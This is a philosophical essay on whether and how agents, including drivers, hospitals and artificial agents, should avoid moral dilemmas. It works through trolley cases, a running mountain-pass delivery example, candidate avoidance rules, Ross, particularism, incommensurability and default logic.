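Much of the public debate about self-driving cars has been about trolley cases, in which a car must hit one person or another. The Moral Machine, an online survey, asked people around the world whom such a car should save. Some researchers have proposed using cases like these to check whether a vehicle's software makes ethical decisions.

Critics reply that philosophers invented the cases for a different purpose. Kamm, for example, uses her trolley case to test a principle about killing and letting die by holding everything else constant. We would need to know the right answer to evaluate a machine with it, and philosophers have not agreed on one. A survey can't supply it, because matching what most people prefer doesn't show that a car's choice is right, and the car would reproduce any prejudices the respondents have.

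The cases are also unrealistic. The commission noted that no existing vehicle has all the information about a crash's consequences that the textbook examples assume, and Rakow and colleagues say that classical dilemmas are rare in everyday traffic. Rarity alone is not a strong objection, since some very rare events will happen in a country with billions of journeys a year, and designers test airbags for crashes that few drivers ever have.

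More seriously, a trolley case begins when prevention has already failed. Suppose one van skids on 1% of its crossings and always steers towards one walker instead of eight. Another skids on only 0.1% of its crossings but always hits the eight. The first van passes the trolley test but kills an average of 0.01 people per crossing, while the second fails the test and kills 0.008. Because a trolley case can test only the steering, a regulator who looked only at behaviour in the skid would approve the more dangerous van. The best van would skid as rarely as the second and steer like the first.

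Trolley cases are more useful for testing rules. In one of the commission's examples, a car on a hillside road comes upon several children playing and can avoid them only by going over a cliff. The commission says it would be wrong to require the occupant to die for others, but also that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who have no part in them. If the children count as uninvolved, the car seems to break one of these principles whichever way it goes. The commission admits a similar weakness in its property rule, since a car that hits a road tanker to avoid injuring someone might cause an oil spill that hurts many more people.

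Rule-makers can use examples like these to see where their principles conflict and to identify situations to prevent. A designer who can't decide whether the car should hit the children or go over the cliff has a strong reason to make the car approach blind bends slowly enough to stop.

### Preventive ethics in hospitals

Hospitals usually call an ethics consultant after a dispute has started. *Preventive ethics* means looking for the causes of such disputes and dealing with them earlier. Suppose a patient is unconscious and on a ventilator, with little chance of recovery. One daughter wants the doctors to continue treatment, and the other says their mother would have hated this. The doctors have a duty to keep her alive if she would want that, and a duty not to force treatment on her if she wouldn't.

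This conflict is epistemic, because the doctors could settle it if they knew what the patient wanted. They could have asked her a week earlier, when she was still able to speak, and it would have taken half an hour. Early conversations can't help in the same way when two patients need the last intensive care bed, because the hospital would still be one bed short. To prevent that conflict, the hospital needs more beds or an arrangement with another hospital.

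Some conflicts arise because one person has two roles. A surgeon who needs a heart for one patient should not be deciding when to stop treating another who might donate it. Hospitals can prevent this conflict by giving the two decisions to different teams. Each doctor loses a little authority, but neither patient loses anything, so the prohibition is very easy to justify. A hospital could also spare its nurses from having to conceal a terminal diagnosis at a family's request by asking patients on admission how much they want to know and whom the staff may tell.

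Early intervention has drawbacks even when it is only a conversation. If one patient in twenty would otherwise end up in a serious dispute, and an early conversation prevents half of these disputes, staff must hold forty conversations to prevent one dispute. At half an hour each, that takes twenty hours. This seems easily justified if it prevents weeks of unwanted treatment, but not if it prevents a mild disagreement about visiting times. Some patients will find the conversation frightening, and some will later change their minds. A hospital should therefore offer the conversation rather than require it, and ask again when a patient's condition changes.

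It is hard to tell whether such a programme works. A hospital could assign some intensive care patients at random to an early consultation and compare them with the rest. If, among the patients who died, those given a consultation had spent fewer days on ventilators, they might have escaped treatment they did not want, or the consultants might have persuaded reluctant families to give up. If the two groups spent equally long in intensive care, the consultations might still have prevented a great deal of conflict. To find out whether the consultations prevented dilemmas, the hospital would have to record how often staff and families faced a choice that they thought wrong either way, and whether patients received the care they had asked for.

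### When others should step in

Prevention is easiest to justify when an agent's choice would endanger people who have no say in it. The souvenir driver may be willing to risk a dilemma, but can't accept that risk on behalf of the two walkers. Closing the pass to souvenir trips limits the driver's freedom slightly and protects the walkers' lives. If the driver risked only their own life, the authority should put up a warning sign and leave the decision to them.

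An authority may also know more than the agents it restricts. Each driver considers a single trip that will probably end safely, while the authority can see that a thousand such trips lead to about ten deaths. If it leaves such a predictable and grave conflict to individual judgment, it relies on people who each have good reason to think the conflict won't happen to them.

Some agents, such as young children, can't make the judgment at all. Neither could the robot that pushed people off the bridge when it only needed to wait a step. Restricting such agents takes away little freedom that they could have used well. For children and tired drivers, the restriction should end when they become able to judge. A delivery robot probably has no interest in its own freedom, so if a shield keeps it off the bridge, the loss falls on whoever is waiting for a parcel or a rescue.

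Those costs are easy to overlook. If a walker dies on the pass, people will ask why the authority left it open, but few will blame the authority if a patient dies because the insulin came by the detour. Officials therefore have an incentive to close too many roads, and companies that want to avoid bad publicity have a similar incentive to restrict their machines too much. When the goal is valuable, outsiders should first try to remove the conflict or add an option. They should forbid the attempt only after counting the people it would have helped.

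Others should also stay out of conflicts that belong to a competent person's own life. A government could have spared Sartre's student his choice by forbidding any only son to enlist, but this would have decided the question for him without reducing what he lost. Nussbaum argues that rich countries owe help to poorer ones but, for similar reasons, should not provide it in ways that bypass the poorer country's democratic choices. She adds that such help may fail because it can weaken the public's will to maintain its own schools and hospitals.

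An authority that forbids the attempt takes on part of the duty it prevents the agent from fulfilling. If it closes the pass to every van, the driver is no longer to blame when the insulin comes late, but the patient still needs it. The authority should therefore make sure the town has insulin before it closes the pass.

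## Can a general rule say which dilemmas to avoid?

"Close the pass to everything except urgent medicine" is a good rule for one road because the authority knows who walks there and what the vans carry. A driver in unfamiliar mountains needs a more general rule, and so does someone designing a machine that will work in places they have never seen. That rule would have to give acceptable answers for roads, promises and jobs without making the agent work out each case from scratch.

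The table shows how five candidate rules apply to the driver's routes, using the same figures as before: a 1% chance of killing a walker on the pass, a 30-percentage-point rise in the insulin patient's risk of dying on the detour, and a 50% chance of having to block the shop door in the street.

| Rule | Street with insulin | Pass with souvenirs | Pass with insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid every dilemma | Detour | Detour | Detour |
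| Meet as few dilemmas as possible | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Never risk a violation above a fixed gravity | Go | Detour | Detour |
| Go whenever the expected good is greater | Go | Detour | Go |
| Go only as a last resort and in proportion | Depends on what counts as a last resort | Detour | Go, if a 1% risk is proportionate |

All five keep the souvenirs off the pass, so that case can't help anyone choose between them.

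### Avoiding every dilemma, or as many as possible

The best argument for avoiding every dilemma is that people are bad at judging when to make an exception. People who want to reach a goal tend to underestimate the danger on the way, and a ban keeps them from acting on that misjudgment. They also give up very little by following the ban when the dilemma would come from making incompatible promises.

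But following the rule would leave beaches without lifeguards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lifeguards have obligations to swimmers that most people lack, because of their abilities and contracts. On a crowded beach, a lifeguard will sooner or later see two swimmers in trouble and be able to reach only one. A lifeguard who resigned to avoid that choice would leave both swimmers, and everyone else on the beach, without help.

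Perhaps the agent should just try to face fewer dilemmas. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* contains a sensible principle of this sort, which recommends one plan over another if it fulfils every value the other fulfils and at least one more. But the principle applies only when one plan does at least as well on every value. With insulin in the van, the detour protects the walkers and the pass protects the patient, so neither plan fulfils every value that the other does.

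Counting dilemmas gives an answer in those cases too, but often a bad one. Suppose one road passes three shops, and the driver may have to block the door of each, while the other road has one bend where the van may hit a walker. An agent that minimised the number of dilemmas would take the road with the bend, because it can lead to only one.

The count also depends on how someone describes the situation. Ross observed that we can correctly describe any act in indefinitely many ways. Someone who posts a borrowed book back to a friend is packing a parcel, keeping a promise and giving the Post Office some work. Similarly, a crash in which a van hits eight walkers violates one value if the van's designer has listed "do not injure people", and eight if the designer has listed each walker separately. Even the number of dilemmas can be unclear. Alexander Dietz describes a small group that ought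 to save two strangers and needs every member's help to do so, but one member ought to save her own child instead. The group's duty conflicts with that member's duty, and it is not obvious whether to count one conflict or two.

### A fixed limit on gravity

A limit on how serious a wrong may be risked corrects the worst fault of counting, because it lets the driver risk blocking any number of shop doors but never risk killing anyone. Tessman's non-negotiable requirements suggest where to draw the line, as do two relations between values that the philosopher James Griffin described, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. One value *trumps* another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. There is a *discontinuity* between them if enough of one is worth more than any amount of the other.

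The rule can forbid every risk of a grave violation only if it relies on something like trumping, which would forbid taking any road to get souvenirs, however small the risk. Discontinuity is more plausible. Perhaps no quantity of souvenirs is worth a human life, but some quantity may still be worth a one-in-a-billion risk to a life.

A sharp limit also treats similar harms very differently. Suppose the rule forbids any risk of permanent injury but allows lesser ones. It would let the driver take a road with a 50% chance of breaking a walker's leg, provided the leg would heal, but forbid a road with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving a walker with a permanent limp. Adding a minimum probability would allow the second road, but it would bring back the paradoxes that Huemer found for repeated risks.

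When the van carries insulin, both roads lead to a grave outcome. If the rule covers only harm the driver does, the driver must take the detour, and about thirty patients die for every walker spared. If the rule also covers harm the driver fails to prevent, it forbids both roads.

### Going whenever it does more good

Comparing expected good avoids these problems because it accounts for how bad and how likely each outcome is. It gives plausible answers in all three columns of the table. But Ross thought it was wrong about promises. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would let you produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross thought you should keep the promise, although a much larger difference might justify breaking it.

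Defenders of the rule can reply that breaking promises weakens people's trust in one another, and that the comparison leaves out this harm. Ross answered by counting the effects on trust. Suppose keeping the promise directly produces 1,000 units of good and another 20 by strengthening trust, while breaking it directly produces 1,051 units but does 30 units of harm by weakening trust. The totals are 1,020 for keeping it and 1,021 for breaking it, so the rule still requires you to break your promise for one extra unit of good. Ross also imagined two men dying together with nobody else around. A promise between them can't affect general trust in promises, but he thought it would still bind.

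The inequality for the mountain pass allows for Ross's objection because it includes r, the weight of any wrong that remains after the best choice. But r is not an amount of good, and the inequality doesn't determine its size. An agent that sets r at zero will sometimes break promises too easily, and to choose any other value it must first make the judgment about duties that it hoped the rule would make.

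Even someone who accepts the rule may be unable to follow it while driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes *standards*, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from *guides*, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor. For the driver, the standard might be "do what has the best expected result", and a good guide might be "take the detour unless somebody's life depends on the delivery".

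### Last resort and proportion

The last candidate rule allows an agent to risk a dilemma only if it has no other way to reach the goal and the goal is important enough to justify the risk. The first condition makes the agent look for snow chains or another pharmacy before it endangers anyone. Kasenberg and colleagues give the best defence of this condition, which is that some apparent dilemmas are "solvable with a little ingenuity". The second condition forbids crossing the pass for souvenirs, even if it is the only road to town.

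If "last resort" is taken literally, though, the pass and the street almost never qualify. The driver with the insulin could avoid any risk of blocking the shop door by taking a detour that adds an hour to the journey, but nobody thinks the patient should wait that long for the shopkeeper's convenience. So the rule has to require only that the agent have no *reasonable* alternative. Whether the detour is reasonable then depends on how much harm it does compared with the street, which is a question of proportion. How long to search for alternatives is also a question of proportion, since the patient may be harmed while the driver is on the phone.

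So the rule depends mostly on proportion, but it doesn't define what is proportionate. At a 1% risk, someone who thinks r is zero will send the insulin over the pass, and someone who thinks r is 30 will send it round. Both can sincerely claim to be following the rule. The rule is still the best of the five because it puts useful questions in a sensible order. The agent asks what else it could do, who would be worse off as a result and by how much, and then how likely and how bad the conflict is.

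### Why a list of forbidden states is not enough

A designer who gave up on finding a general rule might instead list the states that a machine must avoid. The machine would then only have to check whether the state it was about to enter was on the list.

In the mountain pass example, a list of places to avoid can't be right about both deliveries, because it gives "the van is on the pass" one verdict whatever the van is carrying. Forbidding it keeps insulin from patients, and allowing it endangers walkers to deliver souvenirs.

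The designer can fix this by adding the cargo to the description, so that "on the pass with insulin" and "on the pass with souvenirs" become different states, each with its own verdict. But to choose the right verdicts, the designer has to weigh the patient's danger against the walkers', which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

Facts other than the cargo also matter. The patient may have three days' supply at home, the road may be icy, or the walkers may have agreed to the risk. A verdict can also depend on facts about other places. If a helicopter becomes available, the driver should no longer take the pass with insulin, although nothing on the pass has changed. With ten relevant yes-or-no facts, the list needs 1,024 entries, and with twenty it needs more than a million. A computer can store that many, but somebody has to decide what each entry should be. If a program fills them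 in using a formula, the formula is the real rule and the list only stores its results.

A complete list of the dilemmas to avoid may exist in principle. Most philosophers accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so a full description of a situation would settle what is right there. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both defenders and critics of moral principles generally agree that such a list would not count as a principle, because it would include irrelevant details, such as the colour of a van, and would not explain why any entry was right.

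Short lists can still be useful as guides. If the authority knows more than the drivers and has already weighed the considerations, a sign that closes the pass to everything except urgent medicine saves drivers from weighing them again, probably less well. The sign needs replacing when the facts behind it change, but drivers can't tell from the sign alone when that has happened.

### Duties without a fixed ranking

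Ross thought there could be no ranking of duties to settle questions of proportion. He listed duties to keep promises, make amends, return favours, distribute good things justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid injuring people, but wrote that "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down" about their relative strictness. He allowed that some duties, such as keeping promises and repairing wrongs, generally carry great weight. Beyond that, he quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception, and added that this sense of our duty is highly fallible.

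The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports Ross with the example of two duties, keeping promises and preventing harm. Preventing harm matters more than keeping a promise to return a borrowed weapon when its owner has lost his mind. But if the driver has promised to take a patient to hospital for an operation and passes a hiker with a blister, the driver should keep the promise rather than stop to help. So neither duty outranks the other in every case. A ranking also can't settle a dilemma when both demands come from the same duty, as they do for Sophie.

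Computer scientists sometimes rank norms separately for each dilemma. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for testing the moral behaviour of artificial agents, does this with example "morality chains", which list norms in order of priority. For a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient to save five others, the chain puts avoiding intentional killing above saving many. This approach fits Ross's view, but an agent that meets a new dilemma has no chain to follow. Kolker and colleagues instead give each moral theory a single rank that holds in every state, so their planner always has a ranking, even in states where that ranking is wrong.

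Critics complain that Ross leaves people with no principle for deciding what to do. He replied that his opponents are no better off, because somebody who wants to produce the most good has no formula for deciding whether some amount of knowledge is better than some amount of pleasure. This is a fair reply to philosophers, but it doesn't help the driver much. The driver can take from Ross a list of things to check and the presumption that the duty not to injure the walkers is stricter than the duty to help the patient. Neither settles whether a 30-point improvement for the patient justifies a 1% risk to the walkers.

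### Can the same feature count both ways?

Ross thought that each of his duties always counts in the same direction. For example, he thought breaking a promise always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies this. His view, *particularism*, is that moral thinking does not depend on principles, because a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

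The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* begins with an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue. Reasons for action can change in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes with private life.

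For the driver, arriving quickly counts in favour of the pass if the van is carrying insulin, but against it if the van is carrying a bomb. A possible dilemma might also sometimes count in favour of a road. A defence lawyer could take a case because it will bring her duties of confidentiality and candour into conflict, hoping that a higher court will then settle which prevails. If so, all five rules are wrong to assume, in some form, that a possible dilemma always counts against going.

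I doubt that the lawyer's case shows this. She values the court's ruling, but would rather get it without letting down a client or misleading a judge. The conflict still seems to count against taking the case, but less than the ruling counts in favour of it. Some philosophers would likewise say that the driver's real reason was to get medicine quickly to someone who needs it, not speed itself, and that this reason counts the same way wherever it occurs. But the more context we put into a reason, the less often that exact reason will come up again, and the less we can learn from one case about the next.

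Particularists also have a strong argument against absolute rules. Two absolute rules can't both be true if they ever require incompatible acts, so anyone who thinks morality consists of such rules has to treat every conflict as a mistake about what the rules are. This is hard to accept because the walkers and the patient both give the driver real reasons.

People can still reason with each other under particularism. Two drivers who disagree about the pass can compare it with simpler cases, such as an ambulance speeding through a town, and ask what made the risk acceptable there and whether it is present here. Dancy also allows that some features have a default status. Pain, for instance, may be bad unless something explains why it isn't, and when it is bad, its badness needs no further explanation. If the default were to avoid dilemmas, anyone who entered one would have to give a reason,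 which is modest but useful guidance.

Judging case by case works best for experienced people with time to think. David McNaughton, another particularist, called moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". But a principle helps the walkers however good the driver's judgment is. They can decide whether to go to the pass if they know that drivers use it only for urgent medicine, but not if each driver judges each trip afresh.

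### When neither road is better

Every rule that involves weighing two options assumes that one is better or that they are equal. Joseph Raz described a choice between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, in which neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So neither career is better and they aren't equal, which makes them *incommensurable* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense.

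The driver could test the two roads in the same way. Suppose the chance of a skid is 15% and neither road seems better. If the roads were equal, lowering the chance to 14.9% would make the pass the right choice. A driver who is still undecided after that change doesn't regard the roads as equal. There are several explanations of what is going on:

- **Ignorance.** One road is better, but nobody knows enough to say which.
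- **Vagueness.** "Better" has unclear borders, as "bald" does, and the two roads fall in the unclear area.
- **Incomparability.** No positive relation of value holds between the roads at all. Boot thinks that Raz's kind of argument supports this conclusion.
- **Parity.** Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable without either being better or the two being equal. She calls them "on a par".

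Chang supports parity with a chain of comparisons. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem equally creative either. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang thinks such a small difference between neighbors in the series can't make comparison impossible. So Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. We could build a similar chain of mountain passes, each a tenth of a percentage point safer than the last, from one clearly too dangerous for the insulin to one clearly safe enough.

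On any of these views, the problem affects only some cases. Suppose we know only that r is between 0 and 5. The inequality then favours taking the insulin over the pass if the chance of a skid is below 5%, and taking the detour if it is above 30%. Between 5% and 30%, it doesn't settle which route is better. A driver should still take the detour with souvenirs, and the pass with insulin when the risk is 1%.

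In the range without a verdict, an agent may seem free to choose either road, but it has to be careful when it chooses more than once. Suppose the driver can use a gritted pass with a 10% chance of a skid, but swaps it for the detour because neither is better. The driver then swaps the detour for another pass with a 20% chance, for the same reason. Each swap looks permissible, but together they double the danger to the walkers with no benefit in return. A planner should therefore remember which options it has turned down, or settle on one policy before it sets out.

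### When the fork is already a dilemma

A duty to avoid dilemmas can conflict with other duties. The driver with the insulin seems to have a duty to help the patient, which requires taking the pass, and a duty to stay off roads that may lead to a dilemma, which requires taking the detour. If both duties hold, the driver already faces a dilemma at the fork, several miles before the bend.

If the duty to deliver the insulin in time and the duty to keep out of dilemmas were both absolute, we could not apply a code containing them to this driver without rejecting one of two principles of the logic of obligation. The first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that if an agent ought to do something, and doing it necessarily involves something else, the agent ought to do that as well. So if the driver ought to deliver the insulin in time, and can't do so without taking the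 pass, the driver ought to take the pass. But the duty to keep out of dilemmas forbids taking it, and the second principle is that no act can be both obligatory and forbidden.

Going back to even earlier choices doesn't help. If the fork is a dilemma, perhaps the driver should have refused the job at the depot, but if nobody else could drive the van, refusing would also have failed the patient. Each earlier choice involves the same conflict until we reach a time before anyone needed the insulin, when a pharmacist could have ordered more stock.

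Marcus's critics could say that the duty to avoid dilemmas can be outweighed and gets most of its force from ordinary duties. If so, the conflict is much less troubling. The driver has a duty not to endanger the walkers and a duty to help the patient, and must decide which is weightier. These duties conflict, but they don't necessarily create a genuine dilemma. If they were exactly equal, opponents of dilemmas would say that the driver ought to take one road *or* the other, a duty that rules out little except taking neither when there are only two roads.

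### Rules that allow exceptions

*Generalists*, who think that morality does depend on principles, reply that reasons can vary from case to case and still follow a pattern. Kant seems to have thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only if the act is otherwise consistent with the moral law. On his view, the effect of happiness varies, but it varies according to a principle. Dancy answers that any principles that happened to fit such variable reasons would be "cosmic accidents". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people can handle new cases reliably only if the relevant considerations are limited in number and interact in regular ways. Others reply that even wise people fail in completely unfamiliar situations, so their success elsewhere doesn't prove that they follow a complete set of principles.

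Some principles include an exception clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Holton's suggestion that "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, the act is wrong. "That's it" means that no other principle, given the facts, takes priority. Mark Lance and Margaret Little propose that moral generalisations hold in normal conditions. This allows exceptions both when another principle is more important and when the rule loses its point, as in a game where players are meant to deceive each other.

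On Holton's model, the driver's rule would be "if a road may lead to a grave dilemma, and that's it, take another road". If the van carries souvenirs, nothing else is relevant and the driver takes the detour, but a delivery of insulin is a further relevant consideration. Under the rule, the driver avoids the risky road unless there is a special reason to take it, and whoever wants to take the risk has the burden of proof. But the rule doesn't specify which reasons are special enough. Holton himself thinks that each moral truth has some principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all.

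The philosopher and logician John Horty makes a more detailed proposal in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), based on default rules like those of Dargasz's delivery robot. A review of his later book of the same name, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, uses the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If the default that Quakers are pacifists has priority over the default that Republicans are not, we should conclude that Nixon was a pacifist.

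The robot simply followed the priorities it had learned. In Horty's full theory, the agent can also reason about the priorities themselves. The driver might start with these defaults:

1. If a road may force the van to hit someone, take another road.
2. If the order is marked "urgent", take the fastest road.
3. If the chance of a skid is low, rule 2 has priority over rule 1.
4. If the walkers have had no warning, rule 1 has priority over rule 2.

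Under rules 3 and 4, which of the two duties prevails depends on the road and the walkers, whereas a fixed hierarchy always ranks the duties in the same order. If the chance of a skid is low and the walkers have had no warning, the rules conflict, and the driver needs a further reason to prefer one, for example that the patient will probably die on the detour.

Horty's theory also covers *undercutting*, in which a fact removes a reason instead of outweighing it. If the driver learns that the gift shop marks every order "urgent", the label is no longer a reason to hurry. Dancy's example of the drug that reverses colours has a similar structure. A system of stated rules can therefore allow a feature to count in one case and not in another. This weakens the argument that morality has no principles because reasons vary from case to case.

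This gives an artificial agent more guidance than Holton's clause, because a program can work out what follows from a set of defaults and show which one decided the case. When two people disagree about the pass, they can find the exact priority they disagree about. But the logic works with whatever priorities people give it. If someone gave "souvenirs are always urgent" the highest priority, the conclusions would be consistent but would endanger the walkers. A default like rule 3 also doesn't define what chance of a skid counts as low. One of the tasks Dargasz lists for future work is using expected outcomes to set priorities between reasons, which would require the system to weigh probabilities.

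### Deciding who decides

Another response is to agree on a procedure. A rule could specify who gives permission for a van to take the pass, rather than when it may do so. In Dargasz's design, for example, the moral judge may be a group of stakeholders. A road authority could set up a panel that included a doctor, a haulier and some people who walk on the bend. The panel would set the general policy, and a dispatcher would apply it to each delivery and record the reasons.

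A procedure always produces an answer if someone has the last word, even when the values are incomparable or the arguments are evenly balanced. It can also give the walkers a say in a risk they will bear, which none of the five rules does. And the panel can look at what happened after earlier decisions and correct the policy.

Even the right people can give the wrong answer, though. A panel of hauliers might open the pass to deliveries of souvenirs, and a panel of only walkers might close it to deliveries of insulin. To judge whether a panel has the right members, we need some idea of whose interests count and what result would be fair, so choosing a procedure already requires moral judgments. A procedure is also slow, which makes it better suited to setting a policy for the whole winter than to making a decision at the fork, and it doesn't help a driver who meets a conflict the panel never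 considered.

The panel would still have to weigh the patient's need against the walkers' safety. Its members could reasonably begin with the questions about last resort and proportion, treat a grave risk as unacceptable unless someone gives a good reason for it, and write down which priorities they relied on. Two careful panels might then set different limits for insulin, such as a 5% and a 15% chance of a skid, but neither could justify letting the souvenirs through at 1%.
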